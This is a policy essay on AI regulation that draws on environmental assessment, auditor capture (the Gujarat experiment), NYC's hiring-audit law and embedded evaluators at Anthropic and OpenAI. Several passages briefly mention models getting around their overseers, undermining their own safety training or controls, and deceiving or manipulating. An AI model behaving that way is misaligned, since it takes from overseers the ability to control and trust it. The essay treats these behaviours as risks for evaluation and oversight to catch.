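Any numerical limit gives people a reason to stay under it. The Council on Environmental Quality gives "less than one mile in length" as an example of such a limit on an exclusion. A three-mile road would exceed it, but if the road were approved separately as four sections of three-quarters of a mile, each would fall under it. American lawyers call splitting a project this way segmentation. It is difficult to count because a successfully split project appears in the records as several small ones.

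The same loss can occur when no one is trying to evade assessment. Ireland required an assessment for peat extraction only when the new or extended area reached 50 hectares. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), it did not dispute that no peat project had ever been assessed, although small-scale extraction had become mechanised and was steadily destroying bogs of conservation value. The European Court of Justice held that a country may not set a size limit that ignores location and cumulative effects, since a whole class of projects could then escape assessment while together doing significant harm.

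Solar farms in England show deliberate sizing more plainly. For years, a farm of more than 50 megawatts needed consent from the national government instead of the local council, and developers proposed many at 49.9 megawatts. That threshold decided who gave permission, not whether an environmental study was needed, but the incentive to stay below it is the same. A fixed limit works well enough for projects far above or below it, but it gives a regulator almost no help in judging projects close to it.

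### The numbers that bring an AI model under the law

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A provider may argue that its model is harmless despite exceeding this threshold, and the Commission may designate a model below it that it considers dangerous. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The definition in the engrossed Illinois bill, an earlier version of the Act, gives no official the power to add a model below that threshold.

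Computation is a useful trigger because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, and a regulator can check the figure against chip and electricity records. But the computation used to train a model doesn't measure what the model can do. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model acquires much of the large one's ability with far less computation. The Illinois General Assembly's text counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, but doesn't mention computation spent on a different model that supplied the training material. If the large model took 5 × 10^26 operations and the small one took 3 × 10^25, the small one would fall outside the state laws but within the EU's presumption. A still smaller model could fall outside both, unless the Commission chose to designate it.

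The $500 million revenue test in the state laws includes the revenue of a company's affiliates and covers only the previous calendar year. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but nothing yet to sell could therefore train the most capable model in the world without meeting the test. The test spares small firms an expense, but low revenue does not make a firm that can afford 10^26 operations less dangerous. In Illinois, such a laboratory would still have to report serious incidents, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk and publish a basic transparency report, which covers details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. The report would not have to mention any risk assessment, and the laboratory would not need a frontier AI framework or an auditor.

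Both tests are hard to dispute, but developers have more discretion after release. A developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. The Illinois text does not define that phrase, and instead requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer decides when a modification is substantial enough. The large developer is therefore like a project proponent who writes the screening rule for environmental assessment and then applies it.

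Suppose that, under a framework, an update is substantial if it raises the model's score on an internal test of dangerous biological knowledge by at least 10 points. The developer releases a model that scores 40, publishes its report, and then issues five updates, each adding 6 points. Whether any of these updates counts as substantial depends on which earlier version the developer compares it with.

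| Version | Score | Rise over previous version | Rise over last reported version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 40 | – | – |
| Update 1 | 46 | 6 | 6 |
| Update 2 | 52 | 6 | 12, so a new report |
| Update 3 | 58 | 6 | 6 |
| Update 4 | 64 | 6 | 12, so a new report |
| Update 5 | 70 | 6 | 6 |

If the developer compares each update with the one before, no update triggers a report. The public document then describes a model that scored 40 while customers use one that scores 70, and an auditor would find that the developer had followed its framework. If the developer instead compares each update with the last reported version, the same updates trigger two new reports. The statute already measures computation cumulatively, by adding later fine-tuning to the original total, but it doesn't measure changes in behaviour that way.

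The exception for "similarly safe or safer" models in Europe's Code of Practice raises the same issue. It should limit drift as long as the developer keeps comparing new models with one that outsiders examined. If each exempted model could serve as the reference for the next, small differences would accumulate as they do in the table. The developer also judges similarity, at least at first, without the outside evaluators who are best placed to dispute that judgment.

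Models that a company uses only internally escape in another way. The Illinois text defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer could use its strongest model to write the company's own software for a year without publishing a transparency report. The framework must still cover risks from internal use, including a model getting around its overseers. A large developer must also send the state summaries of "any assessment" of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The public can't obtain these summaries through a freedom of information request, and a developer that made no assessment might argue that "any assessment" doesn't require it to send anything.

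An AI developer can produce a tourniquet effect too. Its framework might require the heaviest testing only for models that could help a novice make a pathogen. The developer could remove virology papers from the training data and report that the model falls below that threshold, which would be an improvement if the knowledge is actually missing. Or it could leave the knowledge in place, add a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, and make the same claim. Like the watered road, the filter protects people only while someone maintains it and no user finds a way around it.

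### New York's hiring law, where employers screen themselves

New York City has already tried letting companies decide whether an AI law covers them. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the results and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the tool selects members of each sex and racial group. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

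The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software, but only the one that gives the score more weight than the interview would need an audit, and nobody outside the company can observe that weighting.

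A few months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, trained 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers and look for the required documents, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants across a random sample of 391 employers, drawn from a list of those that recruit Cornell graduates or offer leading internships. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, they found 14 reports and 12 notices.

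Wright and colleagues argue that nobody can tell whether these numbers reflect widespread lawbreaking. An employer without a report might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool is out of scope, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have withheld an unflattering audit. They call this condition "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law. The team wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said that the law did not apply to them. The sample leans towards professional jobs, so rates may differ elsewhere. But Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched far longer, until November 2024, and found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies.

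The published results were also suspiciously good. Of 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine fell below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation, whereas a published ratio of 0.7 could help a plaintiff in a much larger discrimination case. An employer with a bad result therefore has an incentive to decide that its tool is out of scope.

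The city did little to test such conclusions. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called two years of enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's consumer and worker protection department had checked the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also found that 75 percent of their test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one operator advised the caller to complain to the employer.

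All 32 companies had published an audit, so the department had been checking only employers that accepted that the law applied to them. It relied on applicants' complaints to find employers that had wrongly exempted themselves, but applicants could not know which software had rejected them. Wright and colleagues thought that the department lacked the power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it had the power and rarely used it. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about or to study why it received so few complaints.

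### Putting the decision in a regulator's hands

Frontier AI developers will find it harder than New York's employers to deny that a law covers them, because there are few of them, their training runs are enormous, and their revenue and computation are on record. From January 2027, Illinois will also require large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state, which will give officials a list of names that New York City never had. New York's experience with Local Law 144 is more relevant to the questions that AI laws leave to judgment: whether an update is substantial, whether a new model resembles an old one, and whether internal use calls for an assessment. Developers will probably report major releases but leave most of the change in their models unreported, often without intending to evade the law.

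Two changes would address this. The first is to base the requirement for a full assessment on what the model does. A developer could run a short, standard set of tests on every version, including those it uses only internally, and owe a full assessment whenever the results differ enough from those of the last version that received one. These tests would serve the same purpose as the environmental assessment in American practice, a brief study to decide whether a longer one is necessary, and automation makes them far cheaper than a field survey. Developers would learn to score just under the threshold, as they do with any published limit, so the regulator should keep some of the tests secret and change them often.

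The other change is to let the regulator make the screening decision. This would not guarantee strict screening, because American agencies make the decision themselves and exempt more than nine in ten actions, sometimes for projects they want to build. A regulator with a few dozen staff could not study every update, but it could receive a notice of each version with its short test results and have a fixed period to demand a full assessment. It could also publish every decision, with its reasons, in a register. A model's absence from the register would be evidence of a violation, whereas a missing audit report in New York is not.

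## Who chooses and pays the assessor

When a project does need a full assessment, the consultant who studies its effects usually works for the company proposing it. Some consultants probably take bribes, but a client can bias a report without bribery, and the consultant may not notice.

### How a client bends a report without a bribe

The strongest pressure is probably repeat business. Suppose a consultancy earns most of its income from four mining companies. None of them ever asks it to lie, but if one of its reports delays a mine by two years, it will struggle to win the next contract. Its staff know this when they decide whether the loss of a spawning bed is "significant". Credit ratings offer cleaner evidence of this pressure than environmental reports do. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison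 by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one of which charged those companies while the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. The paper also cites researchers led by the psychologist Max Bazerman, who argue that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they try.

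The client also controls what the consultant can find. A consultant paid for one summer of fieldwork will not detect salmon that arrive in October. The client owns the drilling records and flow measurements and decides which to hand over, so a consultant can accurately describe every record they receive and still mislead the reader.

A consultancy that wants to keep a client may soften a report before the client has asked for anything. A Canadian biologist told The Narwhal, a news outlet, about a long and mostly fruitless fight with a consultancy over changes to a report. "It wasn't my document anymore," the biologist said. The provincial assessment office eventually recommended the monitoring system that the biologist had originally proposed. Several current and former consultants told the outlet that strict rules on scientific integrity would help professionals resist such pressure.

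Another biologist in British Columbia, who worked on a large natural gas project, concluded that the loss of fish habitat was a "significant" risk. The biologist asked the National Observer not to publish their name, for fear of reprisal. Anonymous accounts like these show how the pressure works but not how common it is. UBC's *New environmental assessment law is an opportunity to put public trust back*, an interview with University of British Columbia researchers, describes a broader pattern. The researchers found that when projects exceeded environmental thresholds, assessments often did not rate the effect as significant. The proponent had hired or employed the consultants in most cases, so the finding is consistent with capture, but proving it would require a comparison with consultants hired by someone else.

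### Changing the employer in India and China

Rathi (2021), in *The Need for a Robust Review System*, put open questions to 25 randomly chosen accredited consultants in India and received 14 replies. One opinion among the replies was that assessment reports can never be impartial, because consultants write them to get the client's project approved. The consultant also presents the report to the government's expert committee on the client's behalf. The committee tends to judge the presentation instead of the report, and it recommends approval for almost every project.

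Rathi nevertheless doubts that reports would improve just because a third party chose the consultants. The proponent has to remain accountable for the mitigation it promises, and consultants have no reason to write better reports if the committee approves every one. This objection seems right to both methodical reformers and sceptics, because a neutral assessor can still do careless work if nobody checks it.

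In China, local environmental bureaus often owned the firms that wrote impact statements and approved the projects those firms had assessed. Critics called the firms "red-top intermediaries", after the hats of imperial officials. A proponent had good reason to hire the bureau's own firm and expect an easy approval. In 2015 the environment ministry ordered such firms to separate from the bureaus by the end of 2016. The order removed the bureaus' stake in the reports, but proponents still chose and paid the firms that wrote them. Its effect on the quality of statements is hard to isolate, because in 2018 the legislature also abolished the licences that assessment firms had needed. False reporting evidently continued after the separation, since legislators amended the criminal law in 2020 to cover assessors who provide false documents.

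### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when the client loses control of the assessor comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under a High Court order, the state has required highly polluting factories to commission an audit every year since 1996. A private firm audited each plant in the experiment, visiting for about a day in each of three seasons. It measured pollutants in the waste water and the boiler chimney, then sent the readings to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

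The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. Audit teams needed specified degrees and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But both auditors and plants told Duflo and colleagues that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

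With the regulator's help, the researchers changed the system for a random half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They made four changes as a single package:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor.
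4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants still under the old system, which allowed a direct comparison.

| Result | Old system | Reformed system |
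|---|---|---|
| Auditors' soot and dust readings just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, while the back-checks found that 59 percent did. Auditors also reported some very clean plants as only just compliant, probably because inventing an unremarkable number was cheaper than measuring.

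In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported differently under each, so better auditors do not explain the improvement. The higher fee alone does not explain it either. The researchers estimated that doing the job properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than before, while the fee had risen by only 21,000.

About six months after the last audits, an independent survey also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The size of the effect is partly due to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it falls to 0.11 if readings are capped at the 99th percentile. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.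 The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, compared with fewer than 10 percent when it was less than one and a half times the limit. Truthful reports changed behaviour where a regulator was ready to act on them, so they may achieve less under AI laws whose largest fine is trivial to the developer.

Duflo and colleagues put the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive. Because the experiment introduced all the changes together, it can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, so that change probably had its own effect. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the back-checkers might have started colluding with the auditors.

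The experiment tested pollution audits at working factories, not assessments of projects before construction. A second team could recheck the fish counts and water chemistry in an environmental impact statement straight away, but could check the forecasts only years later. Red teaming is closer to the factory audit because a second team could recheck its findings without a long wait.

### How many back-checks honesty requires

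A simple inequality shows why the parts of the Gujarat reform belong together. The figures here are an illustration, not estimates. Let *b* be the business an assessor would lose by filing an adverse report, *q* the chance of a back-check, and *L* the loss if a back-check exposes a false report. An assessor who cares only about money reports honestly when

*qL* ≥ *b*

If an assessor gains 100 by lying (*b*) and loses 400 when caught (*L*), the share of reports back-checked (*q*) must reach 25 percent for the expected penalty to equal the gain. If only 10 percent are back-checked, the expected penalty is 40, so the assessor still comes out ahead by lying.

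A regulator can respond by checking reports more often, punishing false ones more severely, or assigning assessors at random instead of letting clients choose them. If the client chooses, the expected penalty has to outweigh the whole value of the client's future business. Under random assignment, a lenient report no longer wins the next contract, so *b* falls towards zero and even occasional checks are enough. The client could still offer a bribe, but checks make bribery more expensive. At a 25 percent checking rate, the assessor would want more than 100 to take the risk, whereas without any checks a small bribe could be enough.

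The calculation assumes that a back-check always exposes a false report. If it does so only half the time, the required rate doubles to 50 percent. This is a serious problem for red teaming. Suppose an assessor reports that none of 2,000 attacks got past a model's safeguards. A second team can rerun those attacks on the same version and confirm the count, but it will have more trouble showing that the first team avoided the attacks most likely to work. Even if the second team finds a new flaw, it may just have been more skilful or luckier.

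Rahman (2012) describes one remedy in a theoretical paper that Duflo and colleagues discuss. The person who hires an inspector secretly changes what is being inspected, then checks whether the inspector reports the change. In Gujarat this was unnecessary because pollution varied enough on its own. For AI, a regulator could have the developer retrain a copy of the model to answer one category of forbidden questions, then secretly include it among the versions the assessor attacks. An assessor who reports no failures in that copy has not looked hard enough. Planting a flaw costs little, but it tests only whether the assessor can find the kinds of flaws someone thought to plant.

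### Illinois and California leave the choice with the developer

Under the engrossed bill of the Illinois General Assembly, the developer hires and pays its own auditor, as in the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment, or its amount, depend on the audit's results. These rules stop a developer from hiring a firm in which it owns shares or offering a bonus for a clean report. But the audit is annual, so a developer that dislikes one report can still pay for it in full and hire someone else the following year.

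The bill's audit clauses are weaker than Gujarat's old rules in some respects. They don't limit how many years an auditor may keep a client, require a state certificate, or provide a way to strike off an auditor who files a false report. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", disclose conflicts of interest and name everyone who took part, and the lead auditor must sign the report. Signing puts the lead auditor's reputation at risk, which matters somewhat in a small field. But nobody has to repeat any of the auditor's work, so *q* is close to zero unless the state decides to check.

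The developer also keeps some control over data and drafts. It may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions are reasonable for material that could help someone steal a model, but an auditor without notes will struggle to defend a disputed finding. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as confidentiality allows. State officials can ask for the report, but the developer may redact their copy too. The audit clauses give the auditor no right to tell the public that a redaction went too far.

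California has begun by regulating AI auditors rather than requiring audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026, which the regulatory news service MLex (2026) compares. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 has the state designate private bodies, called "independent verification organizations", as qualified to assess AI systems. The state agency has until January 1, 2028 to act on selecting and regulating them, according to CalMatters' legislative tracker, *SB 813* (2026). The scheme is voluntary, and the organisations must remain independent of the companies they assess, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

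An early draft of SB 813 went further, in a way that the evidence from Gujarat suggests was dangerous. If one of these bodies had certified a model that later injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This would have made a certificate extremely valuable, and developers would have looked for the body that gave certificates most readily. CalMatters reports that legislators dropped the provision. Without it, assessors have less reason to be lenient, but developers also have less reason to volunteer for assessment. The registry could still do some good if an auditor removed from it would lose its livelihood, because that would raise *L*.

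OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law and both California bills, while asking Congress for a national standard. BSA, a software industry group, objected that California was building an auditing system before the standards and infrastructure for it existed. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require outside audits of frontier developers and override overlapping state duties. MLex reported in September that the bill had not advanced. The six signatories of the White House Accord also choose their own auditors.

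### The case for sitting inside the project

Gerrard, the environmental lawyer who described the tourniquet effect, saw an advantage in having the proponent hire the consultants, because they work alongside the engineers designing the project and so have more influence over it. A biologist at an early planning meeting can get an access road routed away from a marsh before anyone has drawn it on a map. A government-assigned assessor would see the plan months later, after the company had bought the land and ordered the steel. If Gerrard is right, consultants who depend on the proponent may write worse reports but do more to improve the projects, and studies that grade only the reports will miss that improvement.

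Gerrard's point is good, but it applies to designing a project, whereas the Gujarat example is about certifying one. Different people can do the two jobs. For example, a mining company can keep its own biologist in the planning meetings while a regulator assigns someone else to check the biologist's measurements.

AI makes this division harder, because the checker also needs to be involved early. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that examining the finished model could not have caught failures such as the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider with access only to the model can't see. Apollo proposes placing evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees. That would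 give them Gerrard's early influence but also expose them to the closeness that Bazerman thought incompatible with impartial auditing.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic was the first to try it. In October 2026, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

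METR's publication terms are much better than a typical environmental consultant's. Anthropic cannot veto a METR report and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. Illinois could easily copy this last term.

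METR had already shown how an assessor can deal with pressure on a draft. When METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report Anthropic wrote in February, it published both its original review and a version updated for Anthropic's expected revisions, with an appendix on the differences so that readers could see what had changed. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR also stated that, except where noted, none of the companies had removed information important to its conclusions. The Canadian biologist who lost control of a report had no comparable way to tell readers what had happened.

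The harder objection concerns independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written a month before the terms appeared, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. The post also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

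Under the independence standard in Anthropic's announcement, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But a team that works in Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's laptops, plainly depends on it for its daily work. Anthropic compares the arrangement with the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank cannot send its examiners home, which is an important difference. For METR, *b* may have little to do with fees. After an adverse report, it could lose its access, and with it much of its ability to do the work. METR's main protection for now is that cutting it off after a damaging report would badly embarrass Anthropic.

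OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine their own safety training or controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviours such as deception and manipulation. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

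NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but agreed that the promise remained unmet. The limits matter because scope is one of the main ways a client shapes an assessment. An evaluator given six weeks and a defined subject can report honestly and still miss the worst problem. Apollo did obtain the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so OpenAI can still set a narrow scope but can't present the result as a broad assessment.

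Short pilots also bring back the problem of repeat business, because OpenAI will decide whether to invite Apollo again when its four months are over. A better contract would run for several years and let only a regulator end it early. Duflo and colleagues suggest something similar for complicated businesses, where an auditor needs time to learn how the client works and that knowledge would be wasted if auditors were reassigned every year.

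### Too few auditors

A regulator can't assign auditors who don't exist. The Chicago Tribune opinion column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) argues that the Illinois law describes a profession that does not yet exist. The engrossed bill requires an auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Accounting firms meet the first requirement, and groups such as METR are closer to meeting the second. Anthropic's other two evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, show the same split.

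A small field makes conflicts of interest more likely, as the American nuclear industry found when the company guarding many of its plants also supplied the mock attackers. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Random assignment is also less effective when there are few assessors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If a state had five qualified AI auditors, and two had to withdraw because they had recently worked for the developer, the developer could cultivate the other three. But a developer with only three possible auditors can't easily keep dismissing them. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more in concentrated markets, but point out that reputation did not keep American financial reporting reliably honest.

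Adequate fees would help attract auditors, as they did in Gujarat, where more auditors applied than the researchers needed once the fee covered the cost of the work. A levy on large developers could finance a similar pool for AI, and guaranteed work would give audit firms a reason to train people before the Illinois audits begin in 2028. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told MLex that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit", which leaves little time to prepare.

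Back-checking needs fewer experts than auditing. Computers can do most of the work of rerunning recorded attacks on a stored copy of a model, and a specialist is needed only where the new results differ from the original ones. A regulator without the staff to fully audit even one developer might be able to repeat a fifth of the tests at every developer, if the law required developers to keep the tested versions and auditors to keep records of their attacks.

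## How good the reports are

Checking an impact statement's predictions requires a second set of measurements, which researchers rarely have, so most of them compare the text with a checklist. In the countries studied, most recent statements pass, but they usually describe a project better than they predict its effects. AI developers' safety documents have scored lower so far and show signs of a similar weakness.

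### The Lee and Colley package

Most of these studies use the Lee and Colley review package. Raymond Colley drafted the first version in 1989, just after Britain began to require statements. Later researchers cite the edition by Lee, Colley and colleagues (1999), *Reviewing the Quality of Environmental Statements and Environmental Appraisals*. It divides a statement into four areas, 17 categories and 52 sub-categories.

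| Area | Categories | Sub-categories |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Description | The project; its site; its wastes; the surrounding environment; baseline conditions | 18 |
| 2. Impacts | Defining impacts; identifying them; scoping; predicting their size; judging their significance | 15 |
| 3. Alternatives and mitigation | Alternatives; scope and effectiveness of mitigation; commitment to it | 8 |
| 4. Communication | Layout; presentation; emphasis; non-technical summary | 11 |

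Each sub-category is a narrow task. Predicting the size of impacts, for example, has three sub-categories. The statement should have enough data and describe them, use methods that suit the importance of the effect, and give forecasts in measurable quantities where possible. If it uses a word like "insignificant", it should define the word, perhaps as "not perceptible from more than 100m distance".

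The reviewer grades each sub-category from A (well done, nothing important missing) to F (important tasks done badly or not attempted). The pass mark lies between C ("just satisfactory") and D ("just unsatisfactory"). The reviewer then grades the categories, the areas and finally the whole statement, basing each grade on those from the level below. At each step the reviewer is supposed to weigh the parts by importance instead of averaging them, and Lee and Colley chose letters over numbers to discourage arithmetic.

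Two people grade each statement separately, then compare their sheets and try to settle any differences. A 50-page statement takes about three hours. The reviewers need to know the regulations and the basics of impact assessment, but they don't have to be ecologists or hydrologists. They look for missing tasks, unsuitable methods and conclusions without reasons, and are instructed not to try to refute the findings.

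The package also includes two yes-or-no checks. A statement meets the "minimum requirements" if it gets at least a C on each of 20 listed sub-categories (22 after a later European directive added two on alternatives). It is in "broad compliance" if it also gets at least a C in all four areas.

### Passing without a usable forecast

Suppose a company wants to dig a copper mine above a trout stream. Its statement has clear maps, a year of water samples and a readable summary. On the most important question, it says that drainage from the waste rock will have "a minor effect on water quality", and it doesn't explain how the consultants reached that view. A reviewer could reasonably grade it like this:

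| Step | Grades | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Data C, methods E, measurable quantities F | E |
| Impacts area | Defining B, identifying B, scoping A, prediction E, significance C | C |
| Whole statement | Description A, impacts C, alternatives and mitigation C, communication A | B |

The statement passes with a B, even though nobody could use it to predict what will happen to the trout. It also passes both yes-or-no checks, because the minimum list includes only one prediction task, the one about data.

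The package allows a stricter reviewer to fail the whole impacts area on the grounds that forecasting is the purpose of the assessment. But some researchers average the grades anyway. *Environmental Impact Assessments* (Tilakram, 2018), a South African master's thesis, does this, and *Quality of Environmental Impact Statements in Ghana* (Barimah, 2014) describes adding up the marks. If A counts as 1 and F as 6, the five categories in the mine's impacts area average 2.6, which rounds to a C because the good scoping offsets the useless forecast.

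The EIA Training Resource Manual's *Procedures for Reviewing EIA Reports* (2002), an adaptation for training reviewers, offers a partial remedy by marking some items as essential. If any of these is graded below C, the report should go back to the proponent, however good the rest is. The mine's statement would fail because prediction methods are essential. But the company could pass by adding a page on its methods and keeping the word "minor", because the list of essential items doesn't include forecasts in measurable quantities.

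### Results from five countries

Barimah had two reviewers grade each of 30 environmental impact statements submitted in Ghana between 2008 and 2014. Fifteen earned a B overall, 13 a C and two a D. All 30 passed the area on impacts, even though 25 failed on prediction, mostly because they relied on arbitrary qualitative methods. All 30 also failed the category on emphasis, which requires an unbiased account. Most of them played down the damage.

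The table gives the share of statements with a C or better. Bangladesh has no separate figure for prediction.

| Country | Statements | Overall | Description area | Impacts area | Prediction alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 30 | 93% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Nigeria (oil and gas) | 19 | 53% | 63% | 42% | 37% |
| Bangladesh | 30 | 66% | 83% | 50% | – |
| Egypt | 75 | 75% | 89% | 58% | 47% |
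| South Africa, 2010 rules | 16 | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| South Africa, 2014 rules | 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Reports score higher on description than on prediction, or on the impacts area as a whole, in every country except South Africa. Lee and colleagues had already reported the same tendency in studies from Britain and elsewhere. The samples are small and the graders differ, so the gap between Ghana's 93 percent and Nigeria's 53 percent may partly reflect who did the grading. Comparing grades within one country is safer because the same people gave all of them.

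*A systematic quality assessment of Environmental Impact Statements* (Anifowose, Lawler and colleagues, 2016) found that only five of 19 statements from Nigeria used any predictive modelling, for instance to simulate how an oil spill would spread. Because of confidentiality rules, a single reviewer graded the statements, then regraded six of them four weeks later as a check. The team added a fifth area to the grading, on what happens when the wells and pipelines close, and 15 of the statements failed it. Most of these only promised to follow the government's guidelines.

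Communication usually scores well. It passed in 95 percent of the Nigerian statements and 85 percent of the Egyptian ones, although half of Ghana's failed. A good grade doesn't guarantee that the public can follow the report. Every statement in the Bangladeshi sample had a summary for non-specialists, but all the summaries were in English, not Bengali.

Consultants seem to do well when a map or a paragraph is enough and badly when they have to commit to a number, so the dividing line may not be between description and prediction. Even within the description area, only about 37 percent of statements in Ghana and in Nigeria, and 50 percent in South Africa under the 2010 rules, satisfactorily estimated how much waste a project would produce. Numbers cost more to produce and give opponents something to check, so a proponent has little reason to pay for them.

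### What raises the grades

Britain's environmental statements improved quickly at first. About two-thirds of those sampled from 1988 and 1989 were unsatisfactory, compared with about two-fifths of those from 1990 and 1991. The unsatisfactory share then fell only modestly up to the mid-1990s. Across eight EU countries, the share of satisfactory statements rose from 50 percent in 1990–91 to 71 percent in 1994–96. Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to better guidance, training and practical experience.

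After this early jump, progress seems to slow. *Benchmarking Evaluation of Environmental Impact Assessment Studies* (Badr, Laban and Zahran, 2023) lists results from several countries, including Britain, where 68 percent of statements from 1993 to 2001 were satisfactory. In Egypt, the figure was 69 percent for 2000 to 2007 and 75 percent in the paper's own sample from 2016 and 2022. These studies aren't strictly comparable, but none suggests that practice will fix the remaining quarter of reports that are bad.

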